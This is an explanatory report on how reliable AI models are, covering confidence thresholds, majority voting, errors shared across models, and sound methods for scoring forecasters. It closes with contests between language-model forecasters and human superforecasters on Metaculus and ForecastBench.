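A threshold can also fail on cases unlike the ones used to set it. Rafe and Das included requests that belonged to none of the 150 categories. At a threshold that kept errors on ordinary requests near 5%, Jev still confidently assigned 31% of these uncategorisable requests to a category. Adding an explicit "out of scope" option reduced this to about 20%.

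*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) examined this problem in Jev and a small open decision model called Laya. The models gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 80% to 96% of the time. But confidence thresholds that merely looked good on past data missed their target accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a statistically tested threshold met it in all 190. On new cases from outside the original data, even tested thresholds failed in two of six comparisons.

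Ordinary typing errors broke a guarantee that held on clean text, and a single typo could change a decision to which the model had given a probability of 99.99%. Brom also set a threshold for Jev on English requests to keep 95% of its accepted decisions correct, then applied that threshold to 51 other language versions. The accepted decisions met the 95% target in eight of them. An office that tests its model on clean English examples and then receives messages with typos in several languages should expect more errors than it planned for.

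Laya has fewer than half a billion parameters, and the largest language model that Rafe and Das tested has 31 billion. The company TypeSafe doesn't disclose the size of its model, Jev. The coverage figures are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current models, which may be able to decide far more cases at the same risk. The warning about changed conditions applies to models of any size, because a statistical test is valid only for cases like those it included.

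### Voting and checking

A user who asks a model the same question several times can also take the majority answer. Suppose three answers to a yes-or-no question are each wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which happens with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Tripling the number of queries therefore cuts the error rate by a factor of about seven.

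A majority vote among three answers loses most of its benefit if the answers share their errors. Suppose each answer is wrong 5% of the time, but all three are wrong together in 4% of cases and the other errors are random. The majority is then wrong about 4% of the time. The three answers also agree when they share an error, so the vote can't reveal it. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time it was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, which showed that it was guessing. But it miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" all ten times, so no vote could have corrected the count.

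A model can also check an answer instead of producing a new one. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol gave GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, a mathematics problem and insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong 62% of the time. They had six copies of the same model vote on each answer, and the system tried again if too few approved. This reduced the error rate to 15.6%, at nearly seven times the cost. The checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, so they were not exposed to the misleading objection that had caused the error.

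Watts and Sokol estimate that more checkers could reduce the error rate to one in a trillion for about 109 times the original cost. Their simpler estimate, 50 times the cost, is too optimistic because it ignores that some wrong answers win more approval than others. But even the higher estimate relies on a sample of 100 answers or fewer. A wrong answer that appeared once in 1,000 attempts and fooled every checker would probably be missing from that sample, and adding checkers would never remove it. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee that the most widely approved answer is good, and they recommend separate tests for any high-stakes use.

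### Errors that different models share

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so their answers are not fully independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' errors on two large sets of multiple-choice results. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would have given 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

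Stronger models tested later also shared errors. When models in the Colombian law test were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the best model beat the vote, Manrique and colleagues concluded that voting does not help. That goes a little too far, since voting would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best. But if the models' errors had been independent, a vote among 15 models of average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. Some of the shared errors came from the test itself, since a few of the hardest questions relied on a document the models had not seen, and one contained a mistake.

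*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. On one set of 400 pairs, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. A majority vote of three equally accurate, independent judges would have been right about 98% of the time, while the majority vote of these three was right 93.3% of the time. On a second set, about safety, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, less often than the average judge, at 71%.

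Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges would provide as much evidence as such a panel, using the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from five smaller open models, each used with two different sets of instructions, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5. Strong models shared few errors with weak ones, but adding five weak models to a panel of six strong ones raised accuracy on the first set only from 90% to 91.5%, which was still below the accuracy of the three-model panel.

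*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that no voting method can pick the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. Across 67 leading models, there were almost no such questions in multiple-choice tests, but some in mathematics and programming tasks where the models had to write their own answers. Estimates based on how often pairs of models fail together made these questions seem several times rarer than they were.

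Shared errors also make models less useful for checking one another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models overrates weaker ones, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors when grading the same material, although they work differently from Jev. Using more expensive models did not remove the overlap. Some of the overlap may come from unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human graders, in which case the models were not always wrong.

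### One model in thousands of decisions

Copies of a single model share more errors than different models do, and this matters most when many decisions depend on the same model. Suppose 100 offices each decide 100 claims a month and 1% of the decisions are wrong. If the offices err independently, the total will nearly always be between 70 and 130 errors a month. Now suppose they all use the same model, and its only errors come from one type of form, which it always misreads. If that form makes up 1% of claims, there will still be 100 errors a month. If a change in the law raises its share to 20%, there will be 2,000, and they will all affect people who had to use that form.

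The error rate that the offices measured beforehand would not have revealed this. Independent errors tend to even out over many decisions, so a large organisation can plan for them, but a shared error can affect thousands of cases before anyone notices. People who trained together or follow the same manual also share errors, but they are unlikely to misread the same form in exactly the same way in all 100 offices.

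An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can usually try another employer, but this will not help if the other employers rely on the same model and it made the error. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that ranked the same applicants for the same job and each interviewed the top quarter. If the firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a group of 20, about 20% got none. If every firm relied on the same model's ranking, the figure would be 75%, because all 20 would interview the same people. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the simulation measures how much the firms agree but doesn't measure how often they are wrong.

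Systematic errors can be easier to correct. Once somebody finds that the model misreads a form, a single correction can fix every later case, whereas 100 offices with different bad habits would each need their own. The pattern may also be easy to see across many complaints, even if each decision looked reasonable alone. But the offices have to collect those complaints in one place, and a person has to compare the decisions with the original forms, since a second model may well misread them too.

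## How to compare models, people and formulas fairly

A company that wants to know which of its orders will arrive late could ask its purchasing manager, a language model or a formula that uses past deliveries. All three will be wrong about some orders. To find out which forecasts best, the company has to test them against one another, and small choices in the design of the test can change the winner. A sound test has six steps:

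1. Give every forecaster the same questions, worded so that anyone could settle them later. A manager who chose which orders to forecast might choose the easy ones.
2. Give them the same information at the same time. Someone who answers on Friday has had four more days of news than someone who answered on Monday.
3. Store every answer before anyone knows the outcome, and don't let the forecasters see one another's answers.
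4. Score all the answers with one proper scoring rule, which is a rule that rewards honest probabilities.
5. Score a few simple baselines on the same questions.
6. Decide on the number of questions and the analysis in advance. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs contests between people and AI systems, warns in *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* that anyone who already has the results can usually find a scoring method that favours the side they prefer.

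The plan should also cover missing answers. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models, two of which declined some questions, mostly about politics. Forecasters scored only on the questions they answer can do well by skipping the hard ones. Comparing two forecasters only on questions that both answered avoids this.

### What makes a scoring rule proper

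A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Some sensible-looking rules fail this test, such as one that awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. A forecaster who honestly says 17% will average 0.72 points, while one who says 5% will average 0.80.

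The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, doesn't have this problem. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Any exaggeration or excess caution therefore makes the expected score worse.

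The percentage of correct answers is not a strictly proper scoring rule, because forecasts of 51% and 99% count equally as correct if the event happens.

Another strictly proper rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes extreme mistakes much more than the Brier score does. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it doesn't.

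### Baselines and skill scores

A Brier score means little without a baseline because it depends on how hard the questions were. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25, which is often easy to beat. Metaculus reports that about 70% of the questions on its main feed turn out "No". In its contest for the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions did, so someone who forecast 30% every time, without reading the questions, would have averaged 0.17.

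The base rate is therefore the first baseline to include. For quantities that change slowly, such as unemployment, another baseline is to predict that next month's value will be the same as this month's. Where people bet on the question, the market price is usually the hardest baseline to beat, because it combines the views of many people with money at stake.

A skill score measures improvement over a baseline. For Brier scores it is 1 − *B*/*B*₀, where *B* is the forecaster's score and *B*₀ is the baseline's. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative score. In the town where it rains on three days in ten, the better forecaster had a Brier score of 0.09, and always saying 30% had a score of 0.21. The better forecaster's skill score was therefore about 0.57.

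Whether a model appears to forecast well depends on the baseline it is compared with. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested models on questions from betting markets. GPT-5.6 Terra's final forecasts had a Brier score of 0.217, which was 13% better than always saying 50% but 23% worse than the market price, which scored 0.176.

A market baseline is especially important when forecasters can see the market price. ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI forecasters, includes the price in many of its questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, after allowing for the number of tests. That comparison is a little harsh, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price shown in the questions. But ForecastBench's own models didn't match even the older price.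 When they could see it, they typically scored 68.1 on a 100-point index, and repeating that price would have scored about 70.9.

### Peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus compares forecasters with one another instead of with a fixed baseline. Its peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. With only two sides, this becomes the head-to-head score. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* gives the formula for a team of AI systems ("bots") and a team of professional forecasters as

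100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots say 60%, the professionals say 75% and the event happens, the bots score −22. If it doesn't happen, they score +47, because they gave 40% to that outcome and the professionals gave 25%. An average of zero means that the teams did equally well.

Hard questions lower both sides' log scores, so they have little effect on the difference. But a peer score depends on how good the other forecasters are. Metaculus repeatedly entered a GPT-4o bot with almost the same instructions. It came 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024 and 82nd of 96 three contests later, as better models joined.

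### Leakage in tests on past events

Waiting for outcomes can take months, so researchers often test models on past events and try to withhold anything published after a chosen date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways information about the outcome still reaches the model.

Using only questions that have already been settled can reveal their answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 does this, and one question asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if she had died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test and 10% in another had answers that could be deduced this way. Testers can prevent this by using only questions that would be settled by the time of the test whatever happened.

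Search engines also leak information about later events, even when results are restricted by date. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American elections, an association that dates from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Tao and colleagues measured the problem by recording search results while questions were still open and repeating some of the searches after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters, the later results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the search service. With one service, the filtered later results improved Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score from 0.224 to 0.137, which would have made the model look better than the market.

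Finally, the model may have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish the date a model's knowledge ends, but Paleka and colleagues warn that this date is not a guarantee. A safer rule is to use only events from after the model's release.

Some researchers have instead told models to ignore anything they learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 questions. Without the instruction, the models did much better on events before their knowledge ended than on later ones. The instruction removed only 48% of that advantage. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets (0.232 and 0.243), so the older questions were not much easier.

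The researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204, although the two were about equally good at forecasting events that happened after both models' training data ended. Telling a model to forget an outcome therefore doesn't make it forecast as if the outcome were missing from its training data. Reading the models' written reasoning would not have exposed the problem, since at least 98% of it contained no explicit reference to later events.

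Formulas can benefit from leakage too. The energy company Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A formula tested on the revised figures would use information that nobody had at the time. People can't forget outcomes either, so a test on past events has to use forecasts they made beforehand. Those forecasts may be online, where a model can find and copy them.

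### How many questions a test needs

The best way to compare two forecasters is to take the difference between their scores on each question and average the differences. This removes much of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. What remains is still large. If the differences have a standard deviation *s*, the number of independent questions needed to detect a true average difference *d* is about

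*n* = (2.8 × *s*/*d*)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at 5% significance, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power). With a standard deviation of 0.15, the formula gives:

| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 440 |
| 0.01 | 1,760 |
| 0.005 | 7,060 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. A test with 100 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 0.042 or more, while the best and worst of the four main models in Tao and colleagues' test were 0.027 apart.

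Small samples mislead even more when there are many entrants, because the winner is likely to be lucky as well as good. Metaculus therefore chooses its team of ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals did not answer, then compares the two teams on the questions that both answered.

### Questions that share a cause

The calculation assumes independent questions, but many questions depend on the same events. Metaculus once asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox by a certain date. If the disease spread widely, many of the answers would be yes, and if it didn't, most would be no. The formula for the number of independent judges on a panel also applies here. If the score differences on the 15 questions had an average correlation of 0.5, the questions would provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones.

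In its 2024 analysis, Metaculus proposed weighting each question in a group of *N* logically related questions by log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Three related questions together count as 1.5, and 64 count as about six. Metaculus admits that the right weight is often a matter of judgement. In that contest's interim results, weighting moved one bot from 13th place to 6th, partly because three of its worst forecasts were about geomagnetic storms.

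When many questions depend on the same event, gambling on that event can also improve a forecaster's chance of coming first. Suppose the event is an election that could go either way. An honest forecaster would allow for both results on every question. One who assumed a particular winner throughout would have a worse expected score, but about a 50% chance of an excellent one. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this if only first place matters. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with a new starting date, so that one lucky guess can't decide the result.

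### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

In spring 2026, Metaculus's team of bots trailed the professionals by an average of 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from a deficit of 4.87 points to a lead of 2.37. The difference was not statistically significant, but Metaculus warned readers not to confuse this with a tie. The result is consistent with a clear lead for the professionals or a smaller one for the bots. The contest had 99 questions, and judging by the interval's width, reliably detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650.

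The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, was less careful. In July 2026 it published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ("superforecasters" are people with exceptional forecasting records). It based this claim on several systems being "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, would occur about 41% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 41% chance that they are equally accurate. A test with too few questions would often give a similar result even if their accuracy differed. The institute did add that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially.

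To show that two forecasters are about equal, a tester must set a margin in advance, as in a non-inferiority trial, and then show that the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within that margin in both directions. The spring result would pass with a margin of five points but fail with a margin of three. Such a test needs at least as many questions as a test for a difference. With the same standard deviation of 0.15, a tester would need about 1,930 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good forecasters are within 0.01 of each other.

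### Individuals, teams and whole systems

A claim that "AI" matches "people" should specify which AI and which people. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. Adding more bots doesn't always help. For the following contest, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the ten best bots and −12.08 for a team of all 274.

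People also forecast differently in groups. In Metaculus's 2025 contests, the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench's superforecasters worked largely alone and gave their answers in July 2024, so the ranking compares new AI systems with old forecasts by individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

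A single model's score depends on its search tool. In Tao and colleagues' test, switching the search service changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models. Giving every forecaster the same documents shows which one reasons best from them. But a company choosing between its purchasing manager and a commercial forecasting service needs to let each do its own research, as it would in practice, to see which complete system works best.

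The test should also record cost and time. In Metaculus's second contest of 2025, the bots had two hours for each question and the professionals had two days. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model can do a week of the forecaster's research and analysis in half an hour. If the purchasing manager is slightly more accurate but can assess only ten orders a day, the model may still be the better choice for a company with 300 to assess.

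### Better scores and worse decisions

The forecaster with the best average score is not always the best one for a particular decision. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which half the questions are about events with a 50% chance and half about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% for all the others, and has an average Brier score of 0.125. Another says 5% for every rare event but has some skill on the other questions, and gets a better average of about 0.099 (lower is better).

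Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and a company loses $10,000 whenever an event it hasn't protected against happens. The company protects itself whenever the forecast probability is above the cost-loss ratio. Suppose also that the second forecaster gives 18% on half of the even-odds questions and 82% on the other half, and is calibrated at both levels.

| Cost of protection | Average total cost, first forecaster | Average total cost, second forecaster |
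|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $105,000 | $150,000 |
| $5,000 | $525,000 | $390,000 |

When protection costs $1,000, the company should act on any probability above 10%. It protects against every even-odds event whichever forecaster it uses, so the second forecaster's skill is worth nothing. The first forecaster's warnings of rare events save the company $45,000. When protection costs $5,000, the threshold rises to 50%, and the second forecaster's ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones is worth much more.

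Wang and colleagues point out that a good Brier score also doesn't guarantee calibration. A forecaster can be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones and still state probabilities that are too extreme, which leads to bad decisions near the threshold. A company that has stored all the forecasts can check for both problems by calculating what each forecaster's advice would have cost at its own prices.

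## Language models against human forecasters

The best evidence on whether language models can forecast as well as skilled people comes from live contests, in which both forecast events that have not happened yet. People clearly won these contests until mid-2025. Results have since been much closer, and the debate is now mainly about whether the contests resemble the forecasting that organisations need.

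### Ten professionals and ten bots

In spring 2026, 173 bots entered FutureEval, Metaculus's series of contests for AI systems. They forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus also gave a random third of the questions to ten professional forecasters, selected for their track records. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots had the last 90 minutes of that time. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus then compared the professionals, as a team, with a team of the ten best bots.

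The table gives the average head-to-head score that Wilson reports for the bot team in each contest that included professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
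| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. For example, if the professionals gave it 75%, the bots gave it about 61%. The bots' probability would be 74% at the spring 2026 score and 74.8% at the summer score.

The 19-point improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The further one-point improvement by summer could easily be luck (p = 0.784). The summer gap is smaller than the spring gap, but it is not stronger evidence that the teams are equal, because its interval is wider. That rough interval, shown in the table and derived from the p-value of 0.935, is consistent with either side leading by about six points.

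The best individual professionals still forecast better than the best individual bots. When Wilson ranked everyone individually for the summer contest, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. Combining bots therefore helps a lot, but only if someone selects good ones, since the team of all 274 summer bots did far worse than the team of the best ten. A company that buys forecasts from a single bot is unlikely to match the ten-bot team's results.

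The average also doesn't show how the two teams' wins differed. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and led on questions with numerical answers, but there were too few questions of each kind for this pattern to be reliable.

The human forecasters in these contests may have used AI themselves. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in Telling the Future that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the professionals in these contests did so, the contests compare bots working alone with people who have AI help.

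### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems compete individually on the same questions. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Contestants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they stayed close.

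The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that it had taken less than 150 hours of work and a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The result gives little reason to think that buying paywalled data or having several models debate a question, as some of those companies do, decides who wins.

The result surprised the forecasters. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) reported that Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. In the spring Cup, people had taken the top two places and Preseen's AI had come third.

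The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval about the best human forecasters. Anyone can enter, so the competitors are not necessarily the world's best, as the Hindustan Times pointed out. Each Cup also has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so luck plays a large part in who wins. Midway through the summer contest, only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

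Developers also point to their trading profits. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. This shows that an AI system can find mispriced bets, but not how accurate it is on questions somebody else has chosen, because a trader can ignore every market where the price looks right. Alexander suggests that speed and diligence explain much of the profit, since a bot can examine hundreds of markets a week while a person may spend several hours on one. The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat this because his AI had already taken the easy money.

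### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The claim rests on two kinds of question in its ranking, ForecastBench. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly published figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill in some ways, because many require judgement about unusual events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, which suits a language model.

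AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions too. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

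In the overall ranking, the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, and the gaps for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute cautioned about the age of its human forecasts and said the rankings may change as more questions are settled. It also said the results are more consistent with parity between AI and the superforecasters than with an AI lead.

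Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes the finding, and several of its objections are sound.

### An old baseline and forecasters working alone

The human forecasts date from July 2024, and Good Judgment compares using them to a race that one of the runners left two years ago. The AI systems have answered different, more recent questions, so the institute has to adjust everyone's scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's.

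By this measure, the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters is tiny. Dominus calculated that in August 2026 Cassi's Brier score was better than the market's by 0.0220, while the superforecasters' score was better than the market's by 0.0173, a difference of 0.0047. Only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered had been settled, and reliably detecting a difference that small would normally take thousands. Cassi's higher rank on market questions is therefore very weak evidence that it forecasts them better than the superforecasters do.

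Dominus also found that published scores from different dates are not comparable. The superforecasters' score for market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The institute calculates its 100-point index by adding each forecaster's difference from the market to the market's average Brier score on all questions settled so far. The market did worse on later questions, which lowered everyone's index. Someone who compared the superforecasters' April score with an AI system's August score would wrongly conclude that people were well ahead.

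The conditions in 2024 also put the human forecasters at a disadvantage. Good Judgment says in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters worked alone and had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. About eight of them answered each question, whereas the company's own projects use at least 16, who can discuss a question and update their forecasts as news arrives. The company cites randomised experiments in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

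These are good objections to ForecastBench, but neither applies to FutureEval, whose professionals answer the same new questions as the bots and can discuss them with one another. In 2026 the professionals were barely ahead. In July Good Judgment cited Metaculus's contests to support its case, saying the professionals had won all of them "by a large margin". That was fair for the 2024 and 2025 contests but not for the two since.

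By early December the institute did not appear to have published anything from the new round of human forecasts it had planned for the autumn.

### Whether the questions are representative

Good Judgment's clients mostly ask about unfamiliar political situations and new risks, for which there is little data. Good Judgment argues that ForecastBench has too few such questions, even among its market questions. It cites market questions about whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can research these in sports databases and climate records, much as they would a dataset question.

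Other features of the ranking may favour AI systems. The institute has published the sources of its dataset questions, so developers can prepare for them as the superforecasters could not. ForecastBench includes only yes-or-no questions, although many clients need a range of possible values. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers get many attempts. Because the ranking has more than 500 entries, the top entry's position is probably due partly to luck.

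FutureEval addresses some of this, since people write its questions and many require a number or a choice among several outcomes. But its questions are also precise and resolve within a few months, so neither contest is good evidence about the vaguer, longer-range questions that Good Judgment's clients ask.

### Copying the market price

Because ForecastBench shows many of its forecasters the market price, some models repeat it. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't mention this problem, which the institute had documented earlier.

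The superforecasters saw market prices too. Dominus found that all 90 of their market questions came with a price, and one superforecaster wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. The fair test for both sides is therefore whether they improved on the price. No entry clearly did, but Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

When tested separately, those two entries both did better than the market price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Testing them separately is partly justified because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. But luck alone would, on average, make about two of the 527 entries look this good. If their lead is real, copying can't explain it, because a forecaster who copied even the latest price would only match the market.

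A model that copies the market price adds nothing for a decision-maker, who can usually look up the price for free. The model's accuracy when there is no market matters more. Without access to market prices or news, ForecastBench's own test models scored only 51.5 on market questions, while always answering 50% would have scored 50.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found something similar with 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They gave six models only the question, without search or market prices. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 on events after its training data ended. Always giving the base rate would have scored 0.216, so the model's skill score was about 15%. Three other Claude models, two newer versions of models in the test, did no better. The larger of two small Qwen models roughly matched the baseline, and the smaller one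 did worse.

These are older models, but the results suggest that much of the bots' success in contests comes from research. If a manager asks a chatbot for the odds of a strike while its web search is turned off, the answer will probably be less accurate than a FutureEval bot's.

### The Financial Times test on interest rates

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI system did about as well as the market, and the superforecasters outperformed both. The system's written reasoning listed market prices among its main evidence, and the newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify when the market was wrong.

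Good Judgment's main example is the Fed's rate cut in September 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market had put it in the low 90s, and the AI system's forecast was below 90% before it rose to a similar level. An earlier analysis by the same newspaper, which Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* summarises, found that the superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures prices on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025.

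This is some evidence that skilled people can add information to a market price where an AI system does not, but the sample is small. The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so the comparison covered only about 14 decisions. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 when the event happens, and under a log score it would have received an infinite penalty if the Fed had not cut. The AI was also tested on past events, though the newspaper took steps to prevent leakage.

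Good Judgment also argues that an AI anchored to market prices cannot avoid repeating the market's overreactions. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted sharply towards an end to the Fed's rate rises. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. This is a fair criticism of the system in the test, but a developer could build one that makes its forecast before it sees any prices. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, already bets on questions where its system disagrees with the market. The Hindustan Times reported that FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio had gained 6% since June.

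### What a small difference in accuracy is worth

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times. Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 for a forecast that took five minutes. At these prices, human forecasters have to be noticeably more accurate to be worth hiring.

Suppose a company would lose *L* if an event happened while it was unprotected, and the cost of protection, as a fraction of *L*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Averaged over those fractions, the avoidable loss from acting on imperfect forecasts is *L*/2 multiplied by the Brier score. Improving the Brier score by 0.01 therefore saves 0.005*L*. If a human forecast improves the score by 0.01 but costs $10,000 more than the model's, it pays for itself only when *L* is above $2 million.

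For most questions, nobody would have hired a superforecaster. Alexander's $8 forecast, for example, was about whether a new charitable project would halve the rate of colds and similar infections by 2040. An interested donor would never pay a team of experts to study that question, so the realistic alternative is the donor's own guess.

Whether AI systems will become clearly better than human forecasters is uncertain. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think that chance limits how accurate anyone can be and that skilled people are already near the limit. If they are right, the near-ties of 2026 should continue. Alexander expects a clear answer within the next two years.

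### "What happens if we do this?"

The contests are about what will happen, but a decision usually depends on what would happen under each option. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in November 2026, after talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, that the contest results may not hold for several kinds of forecast. One is the conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a particular party wins the next election.

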